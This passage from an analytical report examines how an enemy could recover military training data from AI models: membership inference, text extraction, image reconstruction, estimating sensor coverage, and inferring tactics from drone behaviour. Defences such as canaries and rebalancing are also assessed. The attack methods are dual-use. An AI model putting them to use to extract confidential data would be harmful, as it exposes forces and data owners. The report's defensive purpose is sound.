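Attacks on models trained on aerial images gave similar results to those on the carelessly trained classifiers. In *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026) tested models that sort aerial images into types of scene. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.7% of members in one dataset and 7.1% in the other. These images are closer to drone footage, but the datasets contain only 2,100 and 10,000 of them. The figures are rough because 0.1% of the non-members in the smaller dataset is at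 most about one image.

The evidence on detectors is older and harder to interpret. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, used the fact that a detector places its boxes more consistently on images it was trained on. They drew all the candidate boxes for an image on a blank canvas and trained a second model to tell from the pattern whether the image was in the training data. On everyday photographs the attack was right about 70% of the time, and 90% when the detector's developer had barely varied the training images. It also worked when the shadow model's data were only similar to the target's, so an enemy without matching footage might still succeed. But Park and Kang reported average accuracy, and almost all the images flagged by an attack with 70% accuracy may be false alarms, as in the example above.

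Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022) found in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models* that models that label every pixel of an image can leak considerably more than classifiers. A detector also outputs more than a single label, so the classifier results may understate the risk for detectors.

Access to a model's internals may help an inspector tell whether an image was used in training. Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Test*, trained an auditing model to do this from the internal activations of image classifiers and reached AUCs of 0.73 to 0.85 on three datasets. Ships and trucks were among the classes that leaked least, and cats leaked most. The method needs known training images, which the ministry has and an enemy usually lacks, so it suits an owner's audit better than an attack.

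For language models, the result depends heavily on how the training was done. Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a much larger scale than earlier work, training thousands of models with up to a billion weights. When they trained a model for a single pass over millions of records, an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a way to test whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data by comparing the model with its public base version. The test uses only the words that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, training has usually raised the probability of the correct words even in those places. The score divides the total increase in probability by the total decrease, and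 computing it requires one run of each model and no shadow models.

One attack was tested on Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights, after the model had been trained in three passes over 10,000 short news passages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly identified 98.1% of the passages as training data. Training only an adapter instead reduced this to 4.3%.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which 100 of 10,000 candidates are members and a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 10 false flags.

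| Test | Members found, out of 100 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights fine-tuned (Ilić and colleagues) | 98 | 91% |
| Image classifier, basic training (Jebreel and Sánchez) | 10 | 51% |
| Aerial scene classifiers (Duong and colleagues) | 7 to 9 | 42% to 47% |
| Language model, adapter only (Ilić and colleagues) | 4 | 30% |
| Image classifier, careful training (Jebreel and Sánchez) | 3 | 22% |
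| Image classifier, careful training from a public model (Jebreel and Sánchez) | 0 or 1 | 5% |

A general-purpose language model that a ministry buys resembles the models Hayes and colleagues tested, because its developer trained it briefly on an enormous amount of text. Most of that text is public, so the weak attack result applies mainly to the records that least need protection. Secret reports are more likely to enter through fine-tuning, perhaps a few thousand of them over several passes, which is the most exposed case in the table. The Pentagon's plan to let companies train on classified data could produce such models.

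Avengers detectors fall in between. A model trained on all 5 million frames has plenty of data, though developers usually make many passes when training detectors. A company that receives only a few thousand frames of Shaheds for an interceptor has a dataset closer to the small image datasets in the table. If the CIFAR-10 results carry over, starting from a public model and varying the images could change the leakage by a factor of 20. The ministry could make both a condition of access.

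### Extracting text

Membership inference can only confirm that a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Extraction requires much less prior knowledge, because the attacker gives the model a plausible opening and looks at the most likely continuation.

Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model can reveal a number that appears only once in its training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole text. When they supplied the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. They also recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

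Records are much harder to recover from large models trained briefly. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their membership attack flagged most strongly in one model, 713 of which were training records. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most exposed record, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting those 50 tokens. An attacker can therefore detect that a text was used in training even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

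Military reports may be easier targets than news articles. Many follow a template, so an outsider can guess the words that come before a source's name or a grid reference. A model is also especially likely to memorise a source's name that is rare in ordinary language but appears in forty of its training reports. The fine-tuned news model above was trained on far less distinctive text, so planners have reason to take this risk seriously even without a published test on real intelligence reports.

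A detector outputs boxes and labels, so nobody can extract text from it in this way. The risk would grow if Britain went ahead with using Ukrainian data for decision support and the systems included language models that summarise reports or answer questions about them.

### Reconstructing images

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the attacker starts without a candidate image and has to search all possible images. Wen and colleagues compared ten attacks and sorted them by the access they require, which for most of them includes the model's weights.

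In the oldest approach, *model inversion*, the attacker starts with an arbitrary image, keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels until the model classifies the image as, say, a tank with high confidence. Later versions use a second model, trained on similar pictures, to keep the result realistic. Critics object that this yields only a typical member of each class, and for a broad class like "tank" an enemy would learn nothing new from the result. Inverting a narrow class is more dangerous. If a detector has a separate label for a new kind of roof cage and Ukraine has only a few dozen pictures of it, a typical example might show which features of the cage the model relies on, and Russian crews could then change them.

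Another attack recovers actual training images. It relies on a mathematical result about certain simple networks, which is that after enough training the weights are a weighted sum of the network's gradients at the training records:

θ = λ₁·∇f(x₁; θ) + … + λₙ·∇f(xₙ; θ)

An attacker who knows θ can search for images x₁ to xₙ that make the equation hold. The conditions Wen and colleagues list include a network that separates only two classes and training with infinitely small steps. *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* (2024) notes that early successes came mainly from fully connected networks with very many weights relative to their training data.

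A military detector is far from these conditions. With 25 million weights and 5 million training frames, it has five weights per frame, while each frame has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Even if it were trained on only 5,000 frames, it would have 5,000 weights per frame. These methods look unlikely to recover a recognisable landscape from such a model, though a few unusual frames could leave stronger traces than the average number of weights per frame suggests.

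A defence against one attack can also make another attack easier. *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction* reports that weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, can make reconstruction easier. Jebreel and Sánchez used stronger weight decay as part of the training that made membership inference harder. A ministry that tests only for membership inference could miss an increased risk of reconstruction.

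Reconstruction becomes much more practical when the attacker sees the gradients that participants exchange during shared training, or several versions of the same model.

### Planted test records

The owner of the data can measure memorisation without waiting for an attacker. Carlini and colleagues proposed planting *canaries*, invented records that the model could know only by memorising them. One of theirs was "The random number is 281265017". After training, the tester ranks the canary against all the other numbers that could have stood in its place, from the likeliest according to the model to the least likely. The canary's *exposure* is

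exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank)

There are a billion possible nine-digit strings, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit. In this experiment the canary ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

Canaries help developers choose between training methods. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, and one memorised so strongly that an attacker could extract a canary planted nine times in its training data. They also used canaries to check for memorisation in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails.

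They found that stopping training early and other common measures against overfitting did not prevent memorisation. Only differential privacy, which adds noise during training, eliminated it, but it made the models somewhat less useful. Jebreel and Sánchez, by contrast, got a large improvement from ordinary measures. The findings probably differ because theirs describes whole datasets of mostly ordinary pictures, whereas a canary is random and a model can predict it only by memorising it. A low average leakage rate therefore does not show that a force's rarest records are safe.

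The ministry could adapt the method for a detector, which can't complete a sentence, by making 1,000 versions of a frame, each with a different invented marking on a vehicle, and planting one at random in the training data. After training, it would rank all 1,000 by the detector's error, from lowest to highest. If the planted frame came first, its exposure would be about 10 bits, a result that would occur by chance once in a thousand trials. To represent real drone footage, the marking should appear in a run of neighbouring frames, because a single frame would understate how well the model memorizes a flight.

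The test works best for accidental memorisation. Training code written to smuggle out data could skip the canary frames if it recognised them, so they should match the real frames in file format, image quality and file naming style.

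## Inferring sensor coverage from the make-up of the training data

An observer may be able to estimate what share of a model's training frames came from thermal cameras, even if nobody can recover a single frame from the model. Such property inference can succeed where membership inference fails because weak traces of many records add up. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that noise in the evidence about individual records can average out over a large batch, making small differences visible in the group as a whole.

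Let P be a yes-or-no test on a frame, such as "did a thermal camera take this?", with P(x) = 1 for yes and 0 for no. The observer wants to estimate the share of the n training frames that pass the test:

r = (1/n) · [ P(x₁) + … + P(xₙ) ]

If 1.5 million of the 5 million Avengers frames were thermal, r would be 0.3. Several properties of drone footage would interest an enemy.

| Property P | What a low share could suggest | Why it may affect a detector |
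|---|---|---|
| Thermal frame | Few thermal cameras, so it is safer to move in the dark | Heat images need different visual cues from daylight ones |
| Night frame | Few flights at night | Dark frames are noisier and show less detail |
| Low viewing angle | Drones mostly look straight down | A vehicle has a different outline from the side |
| Forest, or a particular region | Drones rarely watch that terrain | The background changes what a target stands out against |

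A sensor's share of the images of one class of target is often more useful than its share of the whole dataset. Thermal images could make up 30% of the dataset but only 2% of the images of artillery, and the 2% would be the relevant figure for a gun crew deciding when to move.

Even an exact value of r describes only the training data, which reflects the sensors indirectly. Because the ministry chooses frames to suit each company's task, a company building a night interceptor might receive mostly thermal frames even if thermal cameras were rare. To infer sensor coverage from r, an enemy would also have to work out how the ministry chose the frames.

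### Why the mix of data affects the model

*Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) identified three causes of this leakage and demonstrated each on neural networks trained on synthetic data.

A model learns how likely each answer is for a given picture, and an observer may want to know those likelihoods. For example, if a warm blur at the edge of a wood is usually a tank in one sector and a generator in another, a detector's answer to an ambiguous blur indicates which sector supplied more of its training frames.

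Another cause is a model design that doesn't suit the data. A small detector that can't fit both thermal and daylight images well tends to favour the more common kind. The last cause is that every dataset is finite. A detector trained on 200 thermal frames makes more mistakes on thermal images than one trained on 200,000. Collecting more footage reduces this effect but doesn't remove the other two.

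### Attacks on image classifiers

In the white-box attack, the attacker estimates the share from the target model's weights. The attacker first builds training sets with known shares, trains shadow models on them, and trains a second model, called a *meta-classifier*, to predict the share from a shadow model's weights. The attacker then applies the meta-classifier to the target model's weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer changes the order of the weights without changing what the model does. The usual meta-classifier therefore processes every neuron with the same function and adds up the results, so the order doesn't matter.

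*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) extended this attack to convolutional networks, a common design for image models. For a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, the meta-classifier estimated the share of women with a mean squared error of 0.030, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points. Always answering 50% would have given a typical error of about 32 points over the same range of shares. For a model that judges age from X-rays of hands, the typical error was about 3 points, compared with 20 for always answering 50%.

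They also converted such errors into a number of leaked records:

n_leaked = r(1 − r) / (mean squared error)

The leak can be measured by how many random training records an attacker would have to see to estimate the share as accurately as the attack does. That number was about 11 for the smile detector and 269 for the X-ray model. Nobody can yet reliably predict which datasets will leak this much, so a ministry would have to run the attack on its own models to find out.

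An attacker often does better by ignoring the weights, as Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, found. Their black-box attack chooses between two candidate shares, say 20% and 50% thermal. The attacker trains 50 shadow models for each, sends the same pictures to all of them and to the target M, and measures how far each shadow model N is from the target:

D(N‖M) = average over pictures x of Σ N(x)_c · log[ N(x)_c / M(x)_c ]

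N(x)_c is the confidence that N gives to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the target gives 60% confidence that a thermal picture shows a tank. A shadow model trained on 20% thermal data gives 50%, and one trained on 50% thermal data gives 90%. Their distances from the target are about 0.02 and 0.23, so this picture is evidence for the 20% mix. The attacker repeats the comparison over many pictures and pairs of shadow models and combines the results by vote.

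For the smile detector, this attack distinguished training data with 20% women from training data with 50% women in 90% of trials. The white-box attack did so in 58%, barely better than chance. Suri and colleagues suspect that a meta-classifier cannot easily find the relevant patterns among so many weights. Having the weights is still an advantage, because someone who has them can run both attacks.

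One model judged whether a person's mouth was open, which has almost nothing to do with whether their hair is wavy. Using only the model's answers, the black-box attack could hardly tell whether 20% or 50% of the people in the training data had wavy hair. The white-box attack, which used the model's weights, was right 92% of the time. A ministry therefore can't assume that a property of its training data is safe just because it is irrelevant to the model's task.

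The black-box attack was less accurate under less favourable conditions, but it still worked. Its accuracy on the smile detector, averaged over a range of shares, was 85%. This fell to 78% when the target returned labels without confidences, to 74% with five shadow models per share instead of 50, and to 71% when the attacker built the shadow models on a ready-made face-recognition network that the target didn't use.

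Some published success rates are too high for a different reason. Earlier researchers reported 97% accuracy in inferring whether census training data was 38% or 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced the result, then gave the attacker and the target separate data and kept the dataset size and the mix of labels constant. Accuracy fell to 62%, so the attack had mostly been detecting other differences between the datasets. Russian analysts would face the same problem, since their own footage differs from Ukraine's in many ways besides the share of thermal frames.

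Combining attacks can make up some of the loss. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, ran a black-box property attack on a classifier of small everyday images, and it was right 89% of the time. When they also measured how much carefully chosen noise it took to change the model's answers, accuracy rose to 96%.

Sometimes the observer only needs to know whether a particular party contributed any data. Hartmann and colleagues describe an attacker who tries to find this out knowing only what that party's data generally look like. In a military case, the party could be a brigade or an ally that has never admitted to sharing footage. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, showed that this can work without shadow models. They attacked models that return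 embeddings, lists of numbers summarising an input. Embeddings of inputs from the same source tended to be more closely related if the model had trained on that source, even when the attacker used samples that were not in the training data. A ministry that offers companies a shared image model to build on should check for this.

These experiments used classifiers. The black-box methods should carry over to detectors more easily than the white-box one, because they use labels and confidences, which detectors also return, and don't require the attacker to interpret millions of weights.

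### PropInfer: estimating shares from generated text

Models that generate text or images allow a simpler attack, in which the observer generates many samples and counts how often a property appears. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack with PropInfer, a benchmark built from a public collection of conversations between patients and doctors.

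They made datasets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, with three datasets for each share. They then fine-tuned Llama 1, Pythia and Llama 3 on these datasets in two modes. In *chat-completion* mode, the model learns to predict the whole conversation, including the patient's words, which are where the patient's sex mostly shows. In *question-answering* mode, it learns to predict only the doctor's reply.

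In the *generation attack*, the attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets it continue. Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 texts for each of three openings, had another language model label the patients as male or female, and discarded unclear cases. They used the proportion of women among the remaining patients as their estimate.

The *word-frequency attack* requires more knowledge, because the attacker needs similar conversations and has to know how the developer fine-tuned the target. Huang and colleagues trained five or six shadow models for each of seven shares from 20% to 80%. They counted how often each word appeared in the models' output, kept the words that best predicted the share, and trained a meta-classifier on the frequencies of those words.

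The table gives the average error in percentage points over the three shares. Someone who always answered 50% would be off by 13.3 points.

| Model | Generation, chat-completion | Word frequency, chat-completion | Generation, question-answering | Word frequency, question-answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

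In chat-completion mode, both attacks were accurate. In question-answering mode, the generation attack was worse than always answering 50%, and the word-frequency attack was clearly better than that on only two of the three models. Asking the model directly for the percentage of women was about as good as answering 50%.

All these models were fine-tuned with adapters. In the earlier test on news passages, adapters made individual records much harder to detect, but here an estimate still came within a few points of the true share.

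The words that revealed the share were not always obvious. In chat-completion mode they were mostly words like "his", "her" and "female". In question-answering mode they included "football" for Pythia and "cigarette" and "squats" for Llama 3. A ministry that deleted every mention of thermal cameras from its intelligence reports could therefore leave many other words associated with them.

Huang and colleagues also tried to estimate how common three medical concerns were in 50,000 conversations. With Llama 3 in chat-completion mode, the generation attack was off by 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders (true share 5.1%), 1.8 for digestive disorders (12.7%) and 4.6 for childbirth (10.6%). They suspect that safety training had made the model reluctant to discuss childbirth, which came up in only 0.3% of the texts it generated before fine-tuning. For mental disorders, the fine-tuned Pythia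 gave no better estimate than the original Pythia, so a small error doesn't always mean that the fine-tuning data leaked.

The closest military equivalent would be a language model fine-tuned on intelligence reports or an image generator trained to produce artificial drone footage. The same approach works on other kinds of data, such as networks. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), the attacker generates networks and measures their density to estimate that of the training networks.

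### How many samples an observer needs

Suppose an image generator's output mirrors its training data exactly, and 30% of that data is thermal. An observer who generates m pictures and counts the thermal ones has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 · √( r(1 − r) / m )

The margin of error is 9 percentage points with 100 pictures, just under 3 with 1,000, and 0.9 with 10,000. This agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues, who got the average error for Llama 3 below 2 points with 500 texts. A query limit would have to be very strict to prevent a useful estimate.

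Drawing more samples does not remove bias. If the generator was first trained on public photographs and still underproduces thermal pictures, making them only 20% of the time, 1,000 samples give an estimate of about 20%, plus or minus 2.5 points. The observer would be confident in a range that excludes the true share in the training data, and further samples would only narrow that range.

In one PropInfer experiment, the generation attack mainly measured the original model instead of the data used to fine-tune it. With 30% women in the data, the attack on Llama 1 in question-answering mode gave an estimate of about 67%, an error of 36.5 points. Chance alone would rarely put an estimate from 6,000 texts off by more than 1.3 points. Before fine-tuning, the model had produced 64% women. With 70% women in the data, the error was only 1.5 points, probably because the original model's output was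 already close to the right answer.

An observer can check for this by running the same prompts on the public base model. If the base model and the fine-tuned model produce the same mix, the observer can infer little about the fine-tuning data from the samples.

### What strengths and weaknesses suggest

Someone who can query a detector can record where it succeeds and fails, even though it doesn't generate pictures. The result is a *performance profile*, a set of scores broken down by target and condition.

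Suppose Russian analysts test a captured Ukrainian detector on pictures of their own howitzers. It detects 85% of the howitzers in daylight pictures taken from above, 80% in daylight pictures from the side, 75% in thermal pictures from above, and 15% in thermal pictures from the side. The analysts might conclude that Ukraine has few thermal pictures taken from the side, perhaps because its thermal cameras fly on drones that stay high. But these results could have other explanations.

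| Explanation | How it produces a misleading profile | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard target | A cold howitzer under a net gives off little heat, especially from the side | See whether detectors with plenty of such training pictures also fail |
| Pretraining data | The model started from public photographs, which are mostly in daylight | See whether the base model has the same gap |
| Augmentation, meaning artificial changes to training images | The developer darkened daylight pictures, so the detector copes with night despite few night frames | Compare scores on artificially darkened and real night pictures |
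| Deliberate rebalancing | The developer dropped or repeated frames, so the profile reflects a chosen mix | Difficult without knowing how the developer trained the model |

In experiments, a few average scores have been a poor guide to the exact mix of the training data. In their simplest test, Suri and Evans compared a model's accuracy on two sets of examples with different shares of a group, and assumed that the training data resembled the set with the higher accuracy. For the share of women in the census data, this was barely better than guessing. A related attack in PropInfer used how well the language model predicted texts about men and texts about women. Its average error ranged from 8 to 21 percentage points, and in most cases was larger than the error from always answering 50%.

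Profiles are probably better at exposing a near-total gap, for example if Ukraine had almost no side-on thermal pictures of howitzers. When Suri and colleagues limited their black-box attack to labels, it lost the most accuracy at moderate shares, such as 20% and 80%, and stayed accurate near 0% and 100%.

A crew that knows the detector misses howitzers from the side can use that to hide from it, even without knowing why it misses them. But Russian analysts would have to rule out the explanations in the table before concluding that Ukraine's *sensors* don't cover that view, and that a human watching the video would miss the gun too.

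### Whether a leaked share does any harm

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that property inference poses little risk to privacy. In the paper, disclosure means that an attacker either links a record to the person it describes or learns a confidential fact about a particular person, such as a diagnosis. Property inference does neither, since it reveals the share of records with some property. Examples from the research literature include inferring whether a dataset contained Google traffic, whether its images were noisy, and whether a face generator had trained mainly on white men. Such a leak might embarrass the model's producer, but it would hardly expose anyone in the data.

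Domingo-Ferrer allows an exception for federated learning, where each participant trains on its own data. If a participant is a phone holding its owner's health measurements, a property of that dataset is a fact about the owner.

The argument holds for the people in the footage, since knowing that 30% of frames are thermal reveals nothing about any particular drone operator. But it covers only harm to individuals, and a ministry must also protect facts about the force as a whole. The rules on classification by compilation exist to protect facts such as a low share of thermal frames over one part of the front.

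Civilian organisations can have secrets of this kind too. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that detects hidden cryptocurrency mining on an organisation's computers. An attacker could analyse the model to try to determine whether those computers were vulnerable to Meltdown and Spectre, two well-known processor flaws. This would reveal a weakness in the organisation's security without leaking any individual's data.

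The federated exception also covers more in a military setting. If the participant is a brigade, a property of its data is a fact about the brigade, whose habits are among the things an enemy most wants to know.

Domingo-Ferrer also argues that most attacks on trained models are less effective in practice than the literature suggests. The drop from 97% to 62% in the census experiment supports this. An enemy can also learn about coverage from experience, since Russian crews who move at night soon find out whether drones see them. The enemy gains most from a model where it has no such experience, for example with a new sensor or on a quiet part of the front. A rough estimate may be enough in those cases. A commander deciding whether to move by day or by night needs to know whether thermal coverage is closer to 5% or 50%, and an estimate off by 17 points would usually show which.

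### Hiding the share

The most direct defence is *rebalancing*, which changes the mix of training data to one that reveals nothing, such as an even split. Suri and colleagues found it highly effective, provided the defender knows which property to protect. Adding noise during training did little, because noise that hides individual records leaves the overall proportions nearly intact.

Rebalancing by dropping frames shrinks the dataset. If 1.5 million of 5 million frames are thermal, an even split means dropping 2 million daylight frames, or 40% of the dataset. Protecting several properties at once means dropping more. If 65% of frames are daylight-camera pictures taken by day, 25% are thermal pictures taken at night, and the two remaining combinations make up 5% each, making all four equally common leaves only 20% of the frames. The developer could repeat the rare frames instead, but that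 would make them easier to detect individually. Neither method fills a real gap in coverage, such as having only forty thermal pictures of artillery, because neither adds new pictures.

Other defences, such as *property unlearning*, are applied to a finished model. The defender trains a meta-classifier like the attacker's, then adjusts the model's weights until the meta-classifier can no longer infer the share from them. An attacker with a different meta-classifier may still succeed. The adjustments could also damage what the model has learned about targets, so the ministry would have to validate the model again.

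Language models allow a different correction. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), by the PropInfer team, tests DPO and GRPO, two standard methods for training a model on preferred answers. The training rewards whichever kind of patient is under-represented in the output until the mix is even. The paper compares this with rebalancing and with changing the *temperature*, which controls how random the generated text is. The table shows the results for Llama 1 in chat-completion mode. A larger attack error means better protection, and an attacker who always answered 50% would have an error of about 13 points.

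| Defence | Error of generation attack (points) | Error of word-frequency attack (points) | Quality of medical answers (F1, out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Rebalancing | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Rebalancing protected against both attacks in the first test without reducing quality. In a second test, on medical calculations, it lowered accuracy from 37.4% to 34.9%, while DPO and GRPO kept it at about 37%. These preference methods left the word-frequency attack partly effective because they corrected the mix of patients but not every word associated with it. Changing the temperature fails if users can set it. The attacks used only generated text, so the results are little evidence of how well the defenses would work against someone who inspects the weights. The preference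 methods also have no obvious equivalent for a detector, which has no mix of outputs to correct until someone supplies images.

A ministry could protect the dataset itself by changing the records before any developer trains on them. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) describes a way to do this for text. The method prepares a set of possible mixes of the chosen attributes, finds those closest to the real mix, and picks one of them at random. A language model then rewrites the records to match the chosen mix, reusing relevant phrases from the originals.

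If there are γ possible mixes and the method picks from the k closest, an attacker's chance of guessing the true share of a single attribute rises by a factor of at most γ/k. With 12 mixes and the closest 6, a 10% chance becomes at most 20%. This assumes that the language model rewrites every record correctly and that writing style reveals nothing about the true share. The guarantee weakens quickly as attributes are added. For a collection of political tweets with three linked attributes (topic, stance and sentiment), the same settings give a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the measured results matter more than the guarantee.

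In tests on those tweets, Wang and colleagues reduced γ/k from 12 to 2. An attacker's error in estimating the share of tweets about abortion rose from about 1 point to 10, and a combined score for the usefulness of the text fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

That score measures how closely the new text resembles the old, but a military user also needs the new text to be true. QuanText may turn a favourable tweet about climate policy into a hostile one to change the mix. The same procedure could turn a report of a night-time thermal sighting into one of a daylight sighting that never happened, and a model trained to answer questions about the reports might present it as fact in its answers. Footage would be even harder to alter, because someone would have to convert daylight frames into thermal ones, and an invented heat pattern could train the detector to rely on the wrong part of the vehicle.

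## Inferring tactics and unit behaviour from how a trained system acts

A detector labels what is in a picture, but a drone that searches an area on its own also decides where to fly next. An enemy on the ground can observe those decisions by watching where the drone flies, without capturing or querying it.

Developers often train such systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical score for the results. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe its parts in a survey of the method's security and privacy problems. The *environment* is everything the system acts on, such as terrain, obstacles and other vehicles, together with the way these respond. The *reward* r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in situation s. The *policy* π(a | s) is the finished product, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training searches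 for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A policy depends on its training environment and its reward, so an observer may be able to infer either from how the system acts. If Russian analysts learned that a drone had trained in a simulation of a real trench system, they would know that Ukraine had mapped those trenches and perhaps planned to enter them. The reward reflects priorities, such as how much risk a commander accepts to find an air defence system. Policies that learn by copying human crews' recorded decisions can also reveal the crews' habits.

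### Recovering the training environment

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, were the first to show that a policy can leak its training environment. A program trained to cross a small map kept to its old route after they removed all the obstacles. It had memorised the right moves for one map, and those moves showed where the obstacles had been.

They then trained navigation programs on 20 invented floor plans of seven by seven cells. Each program sensed the distance to obstacles in eight directions, and could move one cell or stay put. The attacker could ask for its action in any situation but saw neither the plan nor the weights. The attack was a search:

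1. Generate random floor plans that obey a few rules of architecture, for example that walls are one cell thick and all free cells connect.
2. Train a new program on each plan, and score the plan by how often that program's actions match the target's.
3. Keep the best plans, and make new ones by splicing pairs of good plans and flipping a few cells at random.
4. Repeat many times, and take the best plan from eight separate runs.

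When the target revealed the probability of each action, the search got 95.83% of the 49 cells right on average, or all but about two. When the target revealed only its chosen action, the search got 89.55% right, or all but about five. Trying random plans for a similar time got 69% and 61% right, respectively. The two targets were also trained with different methods, so the gap between them doesn't depend only on the probabilities.

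In a second experiment, the attacker had to pick the training environment from a list of candidates. The attacker trained shadow policies in each candidate environment, recorded each policy's scores in all the candidates, and trained a classifier to identify a policy's training environment from its scores.

| Simulated system | What differed between candidates | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy of attack |
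|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 17% | 81% |
| Running robot | The same | 17% | 82% |
| Two-legged walker | A setting for the motion of its body | 11% | 89% |
| Racing car | Friction of the road and its surroundings | 20% | 94% |

The whole pattern of scores mattered because a policy didn't always score best in its training environment. A car trained on a normal road, for example, drove just as well on rough ones. Pan and colleagues note that road friction can reveal the weather in which a policy trained. In a military case, a captured drone might fly best in a simulator when carrying a heavier warhead than the one on board, which would suggest that a heavier version exists.

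These attacks rest on strong assumptions. The attacker knew the reward and the possible actions, and in the floor-plan test could query the system about any situation. An enemy who feeds simulated sensor data to a captured drone might come close to this, but a soldier watching a drone in the field sees only the situations it meets. The search also trains a new program for every candidate plan. It took more than an hour for 49 cells and would be impractical for an unknown landscape, though picking the right site from a short list is much more realistic.

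Later research has done little to establish how widely the results apply. *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (2023) still described leakage from reinforcement learning as a neglected problem. Changes in practice have probably weakened the attack, since many developers now train drones in many randomly varied simulations, which leaves no single map to memorise. Pan and colleagues suggested this as a defence but didn't test it or measure its drawbacks. It takes more training, though it should help drones in unfamiliar places. It would mainly disadvantage a drone built for one raid, which would probably perform better after training on the exact site.

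### Working out goals from a detour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer who knows the environment watches a system's actions and tries to work out which reward would make them the best choice. Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone repeatedly flies 14 km to a village although a 10 km route exists. The short route crosses 6 km of open ground and runs for 3 km within range of a Russian jammer, while the long one crosses 1 km of open ground and avoids the jammer.

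Let w be the cost the drone's policy attaches to a kilometre of open ground, and j the cost of a kilometre of jamming, both measured in kilometres of extra flight. The short route then costs 10 + 6w + 3j and the long one 14 + w. If the drone takes the cheaper route, its choice implies

5w + 3j ≥ 4.

Many values of w and j fit, including w = 0.8 and j = 0, where only open ground matters, and w = 0 and j = 1.4, where only jamming matters. The real reason could also be something the observer left out, such as a crossroads on the long route that the crew wants to film.

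The Russians can learn more by switching the jammer off. If the drone detects that the jammer is off, the jamming term disappears. If it then still takes the long route, w must be at least 0.8. If it changes to the short route, w is at most 0.8 and jamming explains at least part of the detour.

Suppose the system keeps to the long route. In another sector without jammers, it then flies 12 km, with 4 km over open ground, when it could have flown 18 km with 1 km in the open. If w is the extra distance in kilometres that it will fly to avoid each kilometre of open ground, that choice requires 12 + 4w ≤ 18 + w, so w is at most 2.

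The observer still doesn't know w exactly, but knowing that it lies between 0.8 and 2 is enough to predict some choices with certainty. Given a choice between an 11 km route with 5 km in the open and a 13 km route with 1 km in the open, the drone will take the second for any w above 0.5, so the Russians can put a gun on that route.

More flights would narrow the range of possible penalties but leave some ambiguity. Doubling every penalty, including the one for distance, changes no decision, so behaviour reveals only their relative sizes. A drone whose map wrongly shows an obstacle on the short route would also take the detour, whatever its penalty for crossing open ground. Pan and colleagues assumed a known reward and solved for the environment, while inverse reinforcement learning assumes a known environment and solves for the reward. An enemy who knows neither the reward nor the environment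 can mistake an error in the drone's map for a rule of Ukrainian tactics.

### Probing a cognitive radar

Some of the most developed military research on this problem concerns *cognitive radars*, which adapt their signals to the targets they are following. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes how a drone could probe one by manoeuvring in a planned way and recording the response. Let α_k be a list of numbers describing the k-th manoeuvre and β_k the radar's response, for instance how accurately it measures along each direction. The observer wants to know whether a single utility function U, a score for how good each response is, explains all of them:

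β_k maximises U(β) subject to α_k·β ≤ 1.

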